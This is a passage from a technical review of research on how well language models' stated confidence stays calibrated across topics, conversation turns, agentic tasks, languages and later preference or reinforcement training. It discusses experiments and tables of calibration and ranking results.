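Confidence training cut expected calibration error (ECE) on every test, and calibration carried over fully to Jeopardy, whose questions resemble trivia. On each of the other three tests, ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell, to within three points. If most of the error was overconfidence, then average confidence stayed between 73% and 78% on all five tests. Some of the paper's examples fit this pattern. The model gave 70% to the correct gene when asked about Tay-Sachs disease. It also gave 70% to a wrong answer when asked which enzymes activate a certain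 protein complex, and only 10% to the right one.

The constant has a lower ECE on every test, but it couldn't help a reader find the false claims. On TriviaQA, the model used a wide range of confidence levels, and accuracy rose with confidence. Band and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much of this ranking carried over to new subjects.

### A score after every sentence

In *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. GPT-4o then uses retrieved evidence to rate each sentence's accuracy on the same scale, giving a middling rating to a sentence that mixes true and false details. A score of 5 can therefore mean that about half of a sentence is right, rather than that it has a 50% chance of being right. The paper's ECE measures the gap between the two ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with the ECE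 of right-or-wrong answers.

The roughly 5,600 training examples came from WildHallucinations, a set of topics that people had raised with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The first was supervised learning. The second was DPO on pairs of responses with identical sentences, where one response had GPT-4o's ratings as scores and the other had random scores. The third was reinforcement learning with a logarithmic penalty for scores that differed from GPT-4o's rating. Each table cell gives Llama-3-8B's ECE, then the rank correlation between its scores and the ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences in the same order.

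| Training | New WildHallucinations topics | Biographies | PopQA topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.151 / 0.59 | 0.261 / 0.59 | 0.278 / 0.53 |
| DPO | 0.054 / 0.62 | 0.061 / 0.67 | 0.040 / 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.082 / 0.63 | 0.111 / 0.69 | 0.051 / 0.63 |

After supervised training, calibration was much worse on the two new sets than on the original one. After DPO, calibration barely changed between the original and new sets, and the ranking did not get much worse either. This is good evidence that stated confidence can transfer between topics in long answers. But the sets are fairly similar, because all three ask for a description of a named person, place or thing.

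The paper also includes a model's answer about the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision on expert testimony. The model rated its confidence at 5 out of 10 for the false claim that every state had to adopt the decision's standard, but at 8 for the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates expert evidence. Later in the answer, it correctly described the trial judge as the gatekeeper, with a confidence of 10.

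Zhang and colleagues then tested the same models on short TriviaQA answers.

| Confidence on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.122 | 0.734 |
| Stated, supervised on long answers | 0.020 | 0.563 |
| Stated, DPO on long answers | 0.069 | 0.712 |
| Stated, reinforcement learning on long answers | 0.063 | 0.692 |
| Stated, reinforcement learning on TriviaQA itself | 0.022 | 0.859 |

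Confidence learned on paragraphs carried over to short answers. The paper describes the result as close to that of the model trained on TriviaQA, which is fair for ECE, but the AUROC gap is about 0.15. The comparison is also uneven, since the TriviaQA model had 174,000 training examples. Supervised training gave the lowest ECE in the table, but its confidence scores ranked answers only slightly better than chance, so choosing by calibration alone would again have favored the wrong method.

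### Claims with their own percentages

A sentence can contain several facts, so *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns confidence to individual claims that can be checked independently. The model reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. A claim counts as correct if retrieved evidence supports it. The system then writes its answer using only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8.

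The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 2,987 example responses and then on 4,000 further prompts. In the confidence stage, they sampled four responses to each prompt and took the one with the worst Brier score. A larger model corrected the confidence stated in that response without changing its claims, and DPO trained Llama to prefer the corrected version. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded true claims while leaving out the words and numbers that express confidence.

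Liu and Wang compared the trained model's stated confidence with a confidence computed from the original model's word probabilities. On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to provoke false claims, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.136 and an AUROC of 0.667, against 0.162 and 0.541 for computed confidence. On LongFact, which asks for detailed answers of several paragraphs, stated confidence again had the higher AUROC, 0.669 against 0.591. On biographies, computed confidence was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.124 against 0.189 and an AUROC of 0.691 against 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model's uniformly low confidence on biographies, where it is often wrong. Uniformly low confidence could explain the better ECE but not the better AUROC.

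The confidence stage itself cut ECE on biographies from 0.438 to 0.195. Accuracy rose from 49% to 65% in the same stage, which could explain up to 16 points of the 24-point drop in ECE. The paper has no test set drawn from its training prompts, so its results can't show how much calibration was lost in the move to new prompts.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding correctness and calibration together, as RLCR does for short answers. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9, and AUROC on FactBench reached only 0.62. They attribute this to the reward covering a whole response, when responses to the same prompt contain different claims. In their view, rewards then differ mostly because of which claims are true, so training does little to improve the stated confidences. A short answer has only one claim, so RLCR's results on short answers may not hold for paragraphs.

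None of these three papers tests whether confidence training on short answers transfers to long ones, which is the transfer that would matter most to a developer. A test would involve training a model to state its confidence in single trivia answers, then asking it for a paragraph with a confidence for each claim. *LoVeC* tests only the opposite direction, and Band and colleagues trained on paragraphs from the start.

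### When the user pushes back

Each reply in a conversation can have its own confidence, and a reply is correct if its current answer is correct, but the user's messages can change that answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models factual questions, then replied with one of eight kinds of objection, such as "Are you certain about that?" or a suggested wrong answer. They stopped after five turns or when the model changed its answer, whichever came first.

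The table gives the ECE of the models' stated confidence before and after the first objection. None of the models had confidence training for this experiment.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.151 → 0.321 | 0.417 → 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.202 → 0.355 | 0.339 → 0.458 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.150 → 0.198 | 0.481 → 0.474 |

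Calibration got worse in eight of the nine cases. After objections, Llama changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell, and its confidence evidently didn't fall enough to match. Confidence computed from the probability of the answer's words sometimes rose when it should have fallen. In almost a quarter of the conversations where it rose, Llama had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

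The proposed solution, MTCal, uses a probe instead of stated confidence. It reads the model's final-layer activations, averaged over the conversation so far. Its training works as follows:

1. Take all the replies at a given turn and group them by the probability of the answer's words.
2. Calculate the accuracy of each group.
3. Train the probe to output its group's accuracy for each reply.

Treating each turn separately matters because answers with the same probability are less accurate after an objection than before one. With 800 training questions from the same source as the test, the probe's ECE after the first objection was between 0.023 and 0.092 in all nine cases. For Llama on TriviaQA, a version that ignored the turn had an ECE of 0.213, compared with 0.023 for MTCal.

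Zhang and colleagues also trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ and NQ. They plot the transfer results instead of tabulating them, and describe the change of subject as having "only a marginal effect". For comparison, the Llama probes trained on SciQ and NQ had ECEs of 0.064 and 0.061 after the first objection. The transferred probe also clearly beat Platt scaling, a simple correction to the answer probability, whose ECE for Llama was 0.134 on SciQ and 0.338 on NQ.

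The probe may transfer well partly because a change of answer is a useful sign of error in any subject. In one conversation, Llama correctly named Henry IV as the first Lancastrian king. The probe's confidence rose from 65% to 75% as the model kept its answer through two objections, then dropped to 44% when it switched to Henry of Grosmont. But training and testing used the same eight kinds of objection, so the probe might do worse on a new style of argument. The paper also doesn't report AUROC. On NQ, the Llama probe's overall Brier score was 0.228, not far below the 0.25 for a constant confidence of 50%, so despite its low ECE, the probe may be fairly weak at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

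The experiment doesn't include a model trained to state its confidence, so it's unclear whether such a model would state lower confidence after giving up a right answer, or would simply do so whenever a user complains. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on single questions and record its stated confidence at every turn of a conversation like these.

### One number for a whole task

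An agent may search the web, run code and read several documents before it finishes. A single confidence number usually refers to the whole task, and "correct" means that the final result is right. An early mistake can make all the later steps wrong, even if the agent writes the last one with great confidence.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses a separate logistic regression to estimate the agent's probability of success. Its 48 features come from the probabilities of the words the agent wrote, and include how these probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, the characteristics of the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A reduced version drops features that don't help.

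The table shows the reduced version's results on new tasks without retraining. "Direct" means that it was trained on data from the same dataset as the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
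| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven datasets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Transfer from SimpleQA worked well on other factual questions but failed on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where both calibration and ranking got worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, but AUROC was the same as with direct training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the kind of reasoning, from answering multiple-choice questions to complex planning. A lower rate of correct answers is a simpler explanation, since the exam is much harder than MMLU-Pro and ranking did not get worse.

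GAIA is a set of difficult tasks for general assistants that require planning and tools. Zhang and colleagues trained the estimator on the other seven datasets together, then tested it on GAIA. It was better calibrated than the same version trained directly on GAIA, but direct training gave a better AUROC and a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). By Brier score, the pretrained estimator did only slightly better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

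Variety in the training data did help. Estimators trained only on knowledge tasks or only on reasoning tasks had an ECE of about 0.26 on GAIA, more than twice that of the estimator trained on all seven datasets. Those seven datasets included both easy and very hard questions, which may have kept the estimator from learning a confidence level that suited only one kind.

The paper includes agents' stated confidence only as an untrained baseline. On Humanity's Last Exam, this confidence ranked the agents' attempts almost as well as the estimator trained on that exam (AUROC 0.614 versus 0.644). The main problem was that it was far too high, with an ECE of 0.656. Confidence fine-tuning might correct that, but testing it would require training an agent to state its chance of success on one kind of task, then measuring the confidence it states on GAIA.

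## Transfer to other languages

A lawyer in Lyon might ask the model the hearsay question in French. If the model learned to state its confidence on English trivia, its 80% now has to remain accurate in a new language as well as on a new subject. Researchers have mostly studied two related questions: how good a model's stated confidence is in each language without such training, and whether a confidence estimator trained in one language works in another.

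### Stated confidence without training

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* tests 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions were professionally translated and did not depend on local knowledge. The paper compares stated confidence, given as percentages and as phrases such as "possibly", with confidence computed from the options' probabilities or from agreement among ten answers.

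Averaged over these methods, English had the lowest ECE, and the difference was statistically significant for every other language except French. But the models were also less accurate outside English, which raises ECE for any model that keeps stating 90% confidence. The paper therefore predicts ECE from the language, model and method, then adds accuracy as a predictor. Accuracy explained another 13% of the variation, but language still had a significant effect.

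The evidence is weaker for written percentages alone. Each method had 84 comparisons, covering 21 language pairs on four measures. Ten were significant for percentages, 42 for phrases and 46 for option probabilities. Percentages were the worst calibrated method overall and varied a lot, which makes real differences between languages harder to detect.

Kyriakou and colleagues also asked two untrained models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, as a baseline for their probe. These are the results on MKQA, a set of open questions with human translations from English into 25 other languages.

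| Language | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 38% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| French | 18% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 27% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 24% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 26% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 14% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

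Both models were very overconfident in every language. Llama was best calibrated in English, but Qwen was better calibrated in Spanish and Russian than in English, despite lower accuracy. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE. For Qwen, this gives about 90% in English, 84% in Japanese and 74% in Russian, although its accuracy in Japanese and Russian was almost the same.

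Models seem to lower their stated confidence outside English, but not in proportion to their accuracy. For example, *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) reports that Llama 70B judged the reading level of French encyclopedia articles correctly more often than that of English ones (94.7% against 88.7%), yet stated higher confidence on the English ones.

### Estimators trained in one language

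Research on calibration across languages began with models that output a probability for each label or answer instead of writing their confidence. Ahuja and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration was worse in languages with little training text and in languages unlike English, according to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026). Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern for question answering in work first released in 2023. The usual fix was to rescale the probabilities using data in the target language or a small translated set, according to *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026). Researchers have since turned to probes, which they test in languages for which they have no graded answers.

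Kyriakou and colleagues' probe takes a learned weighted average of the activations at the answer's last token across all the model's layers and converts it into a probability. They trained it on French and tested it on English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, then repeated the experiment with each of the other languages as the training language. The next table compares the French-trained and English-trained probes with a probe trained on the language being tested. The figures are averages calculated from their results for two models and two question sets.

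| Target | French-trained: difference in accuracy | Rise in ECE | Loss of AUROC | English-trained: difference in accuracy | Rise in ECE | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 points | 0.05 | 0.04 | | | |
| French | | | | 11 points | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 1 point | 0.14 | 0.02 | 12 points | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Polish | 3 points | 0.12 | 0.04 | 14 points | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Russian | 6 points | 0.14 | 0.05 | 17 points | 0.14 | 0.07 |
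| Japanese | 8 points | 0.19 | 0.09 | 19 points | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Ranking gets worse as the target language gets more distant from either source language, with the smallest loss between French and Spanish and the largest in Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude from all the language pairs that calibration transfers best when the answering model is about equally accurate in both languages, because a similar base rate leaves less for the odds correction to fix.

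The English-trained probe's results are consistent with that conclusion but can't prove it, because accuracy also falls as the languages become more distant from English. The French-trained probe's results fit it poorly, since calibration transferred better to English than to Spanish, even though accuracy in Spanish was almost the same as in French and accuracy in English was 11 points higher. Most of the increase in ECE for Spanish comes from one case, Llama on MKQA, where ECE was 0.54, compared with 0.12 for a Spanish-trained probe. Similar accuracy probably helps calibration transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

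In that case the probe still ranked Llama's Spanish answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, so its estimates must have been far too high for nearly all of them. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, suggest a possible cause. They trained probes to tell whether a question rests on a false premise, such as asking when Google released ChatGPT. Even at the best layer, a probe trained on English fell from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer. Much of the difference between languages was a simple linear change in the activations, so mapping the new language's activations onto those of the training language closed most of the gap without retraining the probe.

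Such an offset would push most of a linear probe's estimates in one direction, as seemed to happen in the move from facts to mathematics. Kyriakou and colleagues used the source language's averages to standardise activations in every language, which leaves any such offset in place. Correcting it might fix some of the worst calibration failures they reported, but nobody has shown this, because Xiao and colleagues measured only accuracy.

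The French-trained probe was useful for ranking answers in new languages, but its percentages were not. In all 20 combinations of model, question set and new language, a constant equal to the model's accuracy in French would have had a lower ECE. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.82, somewhat better than the 0.60 to 0.76 for the untrained models' stated confidence in the same languages.

Mathematics gives a more encouraging result. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained an estimator without graded answers:

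1. Sample two answers to each question and record whether they agree.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict agreement from the activations at the end of the first answer.
3. Rescale its output using fresh pairs of answers.

One study tested trained verbal confidence on PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. It split the languages into two groups in four ways (Romance languages against the rest, for example), then trained on one group and tested on the other, in both directions. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.076 over nine reasoning models, compared with 0.175 for untrained stated confidence. Transfer between PolyMath and another mathematics set, GSM8K, gave a higher ECE of 0.095, so changing the language seems to have been no harder than changing the problems. Mathematics may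 be an easy case, though, because the final answer is usually written the same way in every language.

The largest study, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 decision models in 14 languages, using matched questions to compare each language with English. Developers fine-tune these models to output a probability for each option, for instance when choosing a tool or flagging a harmful request. Accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

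Software that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold set in English may accept more wrong answers in another language. Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were right, which is twice the error rate. AUROC also fell, from 0.895 in English to 0.853 on the matching Tamil questions.

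### Translation and confidence words

Some of these differences may come from the test questions. Du and colleagues gave the models the same reading comprehension and inference questions in two versions, one translated by people and one by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of question set and language, and significantly higher in 12.

| Question set | Human translation | Language model's translation | English |
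|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 94.1% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| XNLI (inference) | 81.2% | 87.1% | 91.2% |

Overconfidence was also lower on the language model's translations. Du and colleagues think these translations are easier for the models because they stay closer to the English source. A developer who tests confidence on questions a language model translated from English could therefore find good transfer that would not hold for questions people write in their own language.

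The result doesn't extend to all machine translation. Accuracy fell 5.3 points from English on questions that came with an older dataset's own machine translations and 4.1 points on questions with human translations, although the two groups contained different questions. Poor translation may also have affected the French-trained probe. On Global-MMLU, where Google Translate produced some of the Russian text, the probe's ECE in Russian was 0.25 higher than that of a Russian-trained probe. On MKQA, where people translated everything, it was about 0.03 higher. The two datasets also cover different subjects, so translation is only one possible explanation.

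Automatic graders can also miss correct answers, which makes a model look less accurate, and therefore more overconfident, than it is. When Kyriakou and colleagues checked their grader against native speakers on a small sample, it accepted only 62% of the correct Japanese answers.

A literal translation of a confidence phrase may not convey the same probability. In a survey in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, native speakers of the seven languages each read 80 answers and gave the lowest and highest probability that the wording suggested. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the least confident ones. Japanese speakers also disagreed among themselves about answers with two hedges, such as having no real confidence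 but choosing B for now. Some took this as close to 0% and others as moderate doubt.

A model that learned to use "fairly sure" correctly in English could therefore mislead Japanese readers even if its internal estimate were perfect. Percentages avoid this problem as long as the model writes them the same way in both languages.

### Confidence training in one language

A direct test would train a model to state its confidence in one language, then measure how well calibrated its stated confidence is in others. A limited literature search turned up no such experiment, though one may exist. MKQA would suit this test because it has the same questions in 26 languages. Researchers could train on the English questions, then test on different questions in French, asking for the confidence once in French and once in English. If calibration were good only when the request was in English, the model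 could still estimate how likely its French answers were to be correct but could not express that estimate accurately in French.

The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who fine-tuned three base models as decision models on 24,000 questions. They trained some versions only on English and others on a mixture that was half English, with the rest in the other 13 languages. The table shows how many points more overconfident each model was in the other languages than in English.

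| Base model | Before training | Trained on English only | Trained on all 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Du and colleagues treat differences of less than one point as noise. By that standard, training on English alone made the two Qwen models' confidence more consistent across languages, and adding the other languages brought no further benefit. This is a good sign for transfer, but the confidence measured here is a probability computed over a fixed list of options. Verbal confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, and the language of the prompt could change what it writes.

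Training in English can also make a model worse in other languages without affecting its English test results much. When Du and colleagues added English examples of judging whether a search result is relevant to the training data, Qwen3.8's accuracy on the same task in Tamil fell from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its English accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. Unless its confidence fell as much, the model would have become badly overconfident in Tamil.

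Changes in a model's overall confidence seem to spread between languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses, made models more overconfident even in languages that the examples probably didn't include. So training a model to state lower confidence in English may well lower its stated confidence in French too. That would improve ECE for most untrained models, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to give lower confidence to the French answers that are more likely to be wrong.

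A model that rejects more flawed questions may also reject more sound ones. When Xiao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that a question might rest on a false premise, its success rate on such questions in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44%. But all of the questions had false premises, so a model that had only become more suspicious would also have improved. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tests two models adapted to a particular language, using both solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems and a prompt warning that some had no solution. In the adapted language, the models rejected more of the unsolvable problems, but also more of the solvable ones.

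A developer can check for such failures by grading some answers in the new language. With 200 graded answers per language, Du and colleagues could reset their confidence thresholds so that 94.7% of accepted answers were right, just short of the 95% target. Using 500 answers raised this only to 94.9%. To reach the target, they could accept only 60% of the Tamil answers, compared with 85% of the English ones, because the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil.

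## What later training does to learned calibration

A developer who has taught a model to state its confidence will often train it again, perhaps to make it more helpful or better at mathematics. That could undo the calibration by accident. The most direct test would have three steps:

1. Train a model to state its confidence on trivia, then measure calibration and ranking on new trivia questions and on law.
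2. Give it ordinary preference training, using conversations that contain no confidence numbers.
3. Ask the same questions again and repeat the measurements.

Two more copies of the model would make the result easier to interpret. One would skip the calibration training, to show what preference training does without it. The other would replace preference training with the same amount of neutral training, because any long run of updates might make a model forget its calibration. Researchers should also score confidence on a fixed set of answers, as Lin and colleagues did, and report AUROC as well as ECE, to show whether the model had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones or had only shifted its confidence scale. The same design would work for a model trained to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

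The studies below each leave out part of this design. Most start from a model without confidence training, and several measure the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens instead of the confidence it states in writing.

### Before and after preference training

The early evidence comes from token probabilities. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 with first observing that preference training such as RLHF can spoil a pretrained model's good calibration. Developers rarely publish such measurements now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

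Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, traced the damage to instruction tuning, the stage before RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B on example instructions and responses, then applied RLHF, and measured the ECE of token probabilities on ordinary text, Wikipedia facts and exam questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks. RLHF did not make it significantly worse, even after three passes through the data. However, they ran RLHF with LoRA adapters, which had also reduced the harm from instruction tuning, so RLHF that updated all the weights might have done more damage.

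Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its RLHF-trained version and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities. They then asked five chat models to write their confidence as a percentage, and compared this with a probability estimated from ten sampled answers. The written percentage had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the sampling estimate. On TruthfulQA, the ECE of the written percentage was still high for all five models, between 0.345 and 0.440. Tian and colleagues did not measure written confidence before RLHF, so we can't tell from their results whether RLHF damaged it.

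### Why preference training could inflate confidence

Preference training could affect stated confidence directly through the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. If a reward model scores "Confidence: 90%" slightly above "Confidence: 30%" after the same legal answer, reinforcement learning would push the language model towards writing 90% every time, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the number is accurate. With enough of this training, the stated percentages would no longer match the model's accuracy, or even be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

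Xiao and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training typically makes the model favour it much more than 70% of the time. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

Preference collapse explains overconfident token probabilities better than overconfident written numbers. For example, a model might write 70% in six responses out of ten and 90% in the other four. If preference collapse made it always write the more common number, its average stated confidence would fall from 78% to 70%. A biased reward model is therefore the more worrying explanation for a developer who relies on stated confidence.

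Rewarding correctness can also train away a learned habit of declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If the training reward does the same, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

### Three kinds of training on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared supervised training, DPO and GRPO by training three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data for 1,600 steps each. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a question against each other. The data covered seven tasks, such as arithmetic, trivia and news classification, and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

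On classification tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. On the other tasks, it is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model judges its own answer. None of their measurements uses written percentages. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
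| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues argue that the training objective explains the difference. Suppose the best estimate available to the model is that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The supervised loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%. But if reinforcement learning gives one point for each correct judgment, a model that always outputs "Yes" earns 0.60 on average, while one that outputs "Yes" 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The reward therefore pushes the probability towards 100%. They argue that DPO has a similar effect because it rewards widening the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one.

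The results are stronger evidence for supervised training than against GRPO and DPO. Both methods lowered ECE compared with the starting model, although the paper's summary says they made confidence less reliable. Higher accuracy could explain most of that improvement. Only DPO clearly made confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, mainly on arithmetic, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have done much of the damage. The data also came from tasks with known answers, so the experiment is a poor substitute for testing preference training on conversations.

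Overly sharp probabilities make confidence thresholds less useful. In another test, Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, giving the developer much more control over how often the model looked up documents.

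### Rewarding only correct answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They report that the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This confidence appears to be a token probability, since the overconfidence figures reported with it match the paper's token-probability results.

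But the confidence levels are hard to reconcile with those results. After training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 42.5% and the ECE of its token probabilities was 0.370. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can't have been above about 80%. The paper may have computed the two sets of figures differently. The rise is plausible, but 0.98 isn't a reliable estimate of how confident the model became, and it doesn't measure written confidence.

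Ma and colleagues also measured written confidence before and after training. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They used the same model, training problems and five mathematics tests, and added five sets of factual questions.

| Written confidence, before → after | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Ma and colleagues) | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
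| Mathematics (Ni and colleagues) | 47.3% → 60.2% | 0.508 → 0.339 | 0.631 → 0.723 |
| Factual questions (Ni and colleagues) | 31.2% → 31.1% | 0.638 → 0.612 | 0.580 → 0.612 |

ECE fell in all three cases, but on mathematics this was largely because accuracy rose. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, an 11-point rise in accuracy should have cut ECE by about 11 points if confidence had stayed the same. ECE fell by only 6 points, so the model's written confidence probably rose by about 5 points.

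The two studies disagree about ranking, and missing confidence numbers may be part of the reason. Ni and colleagues measured accuracy on all responses but calibration only on those with a valid confidence. On MATH-500, the trained model had an accuracy of 85.2% and a mean confidence of 99.7%. If both figures covered the same responses, ECE would be at least 0.145, but the reported ECE is 0.059. At least 9% of the responses must therefore have lacked a valid confidence, and most of those must have been wrong. The starting model's figures show no such mismatch. Later training may make a model less reliable at giving a valid confidence number, and a calibration score that excludes those responses would not show this.

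Training on mathematics left written confidence on factual questions almost unchanged, with a mean of 93% before and 91% after. This is mildly reassuring, although Damani and colleagues found slightly worse calibration on new subjects after correctness-only training. But all these models already wrote very high numbers after nearly every answer, so they had little calibration to lose. These results may therefore understate the loss in a model that had first learned to write 30% when appropriate.

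A reward that doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence can still change it. If the model writes its confidence in each response, the usual training method reinforces every word of a successful response, including the number. Suppose a model writes 90% mostly after right answers and 30% mostly after wrong ones. Training will make 90% more common and 30% rarer, even on questions where 30% was accurate. This can't happen if the model doesn't write its confidence during training, but changes to the shared parameters could still affect the numbers it writes later.

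### Separating the two rewards

Ma and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. If a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to carry higher confidence, shifting probability towards right answers also raises its average confidence. They prove that the update improving accuracy therefore points partly against the one improving calibration.

But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, even though accuracy is rising too. With a squared penalty, the conflict disappears when both can change. Shifting probability towards right answers raises accuracy at least as fast as it raises average confidence, so the gap between them can't widen. The case for keeping the two objectives separate therefore depends on experiments.

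Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence number. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for being correct. The confidence earns its own reward:

confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

target = *λ* × success rate on the question + (1 − *λ*) × grade of this answer

The success rate comes from eight responses to the same question, and *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. Each reward updates only its own part of the response, so a right answer no longer reinforces whatever confidence number followed it.

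DCPO's absolute penalty is questionable because it encourages confidence that is too extreme whenever the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose such a model gets a question right 60% of the time. With *λ* at one half, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The average absolute penalty is lowest when the model states 80% confidence, because the higher target occurs more often. A squared penalty would be lowest on average at 60%, the true probability. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, the absolute penalty favours 15%.

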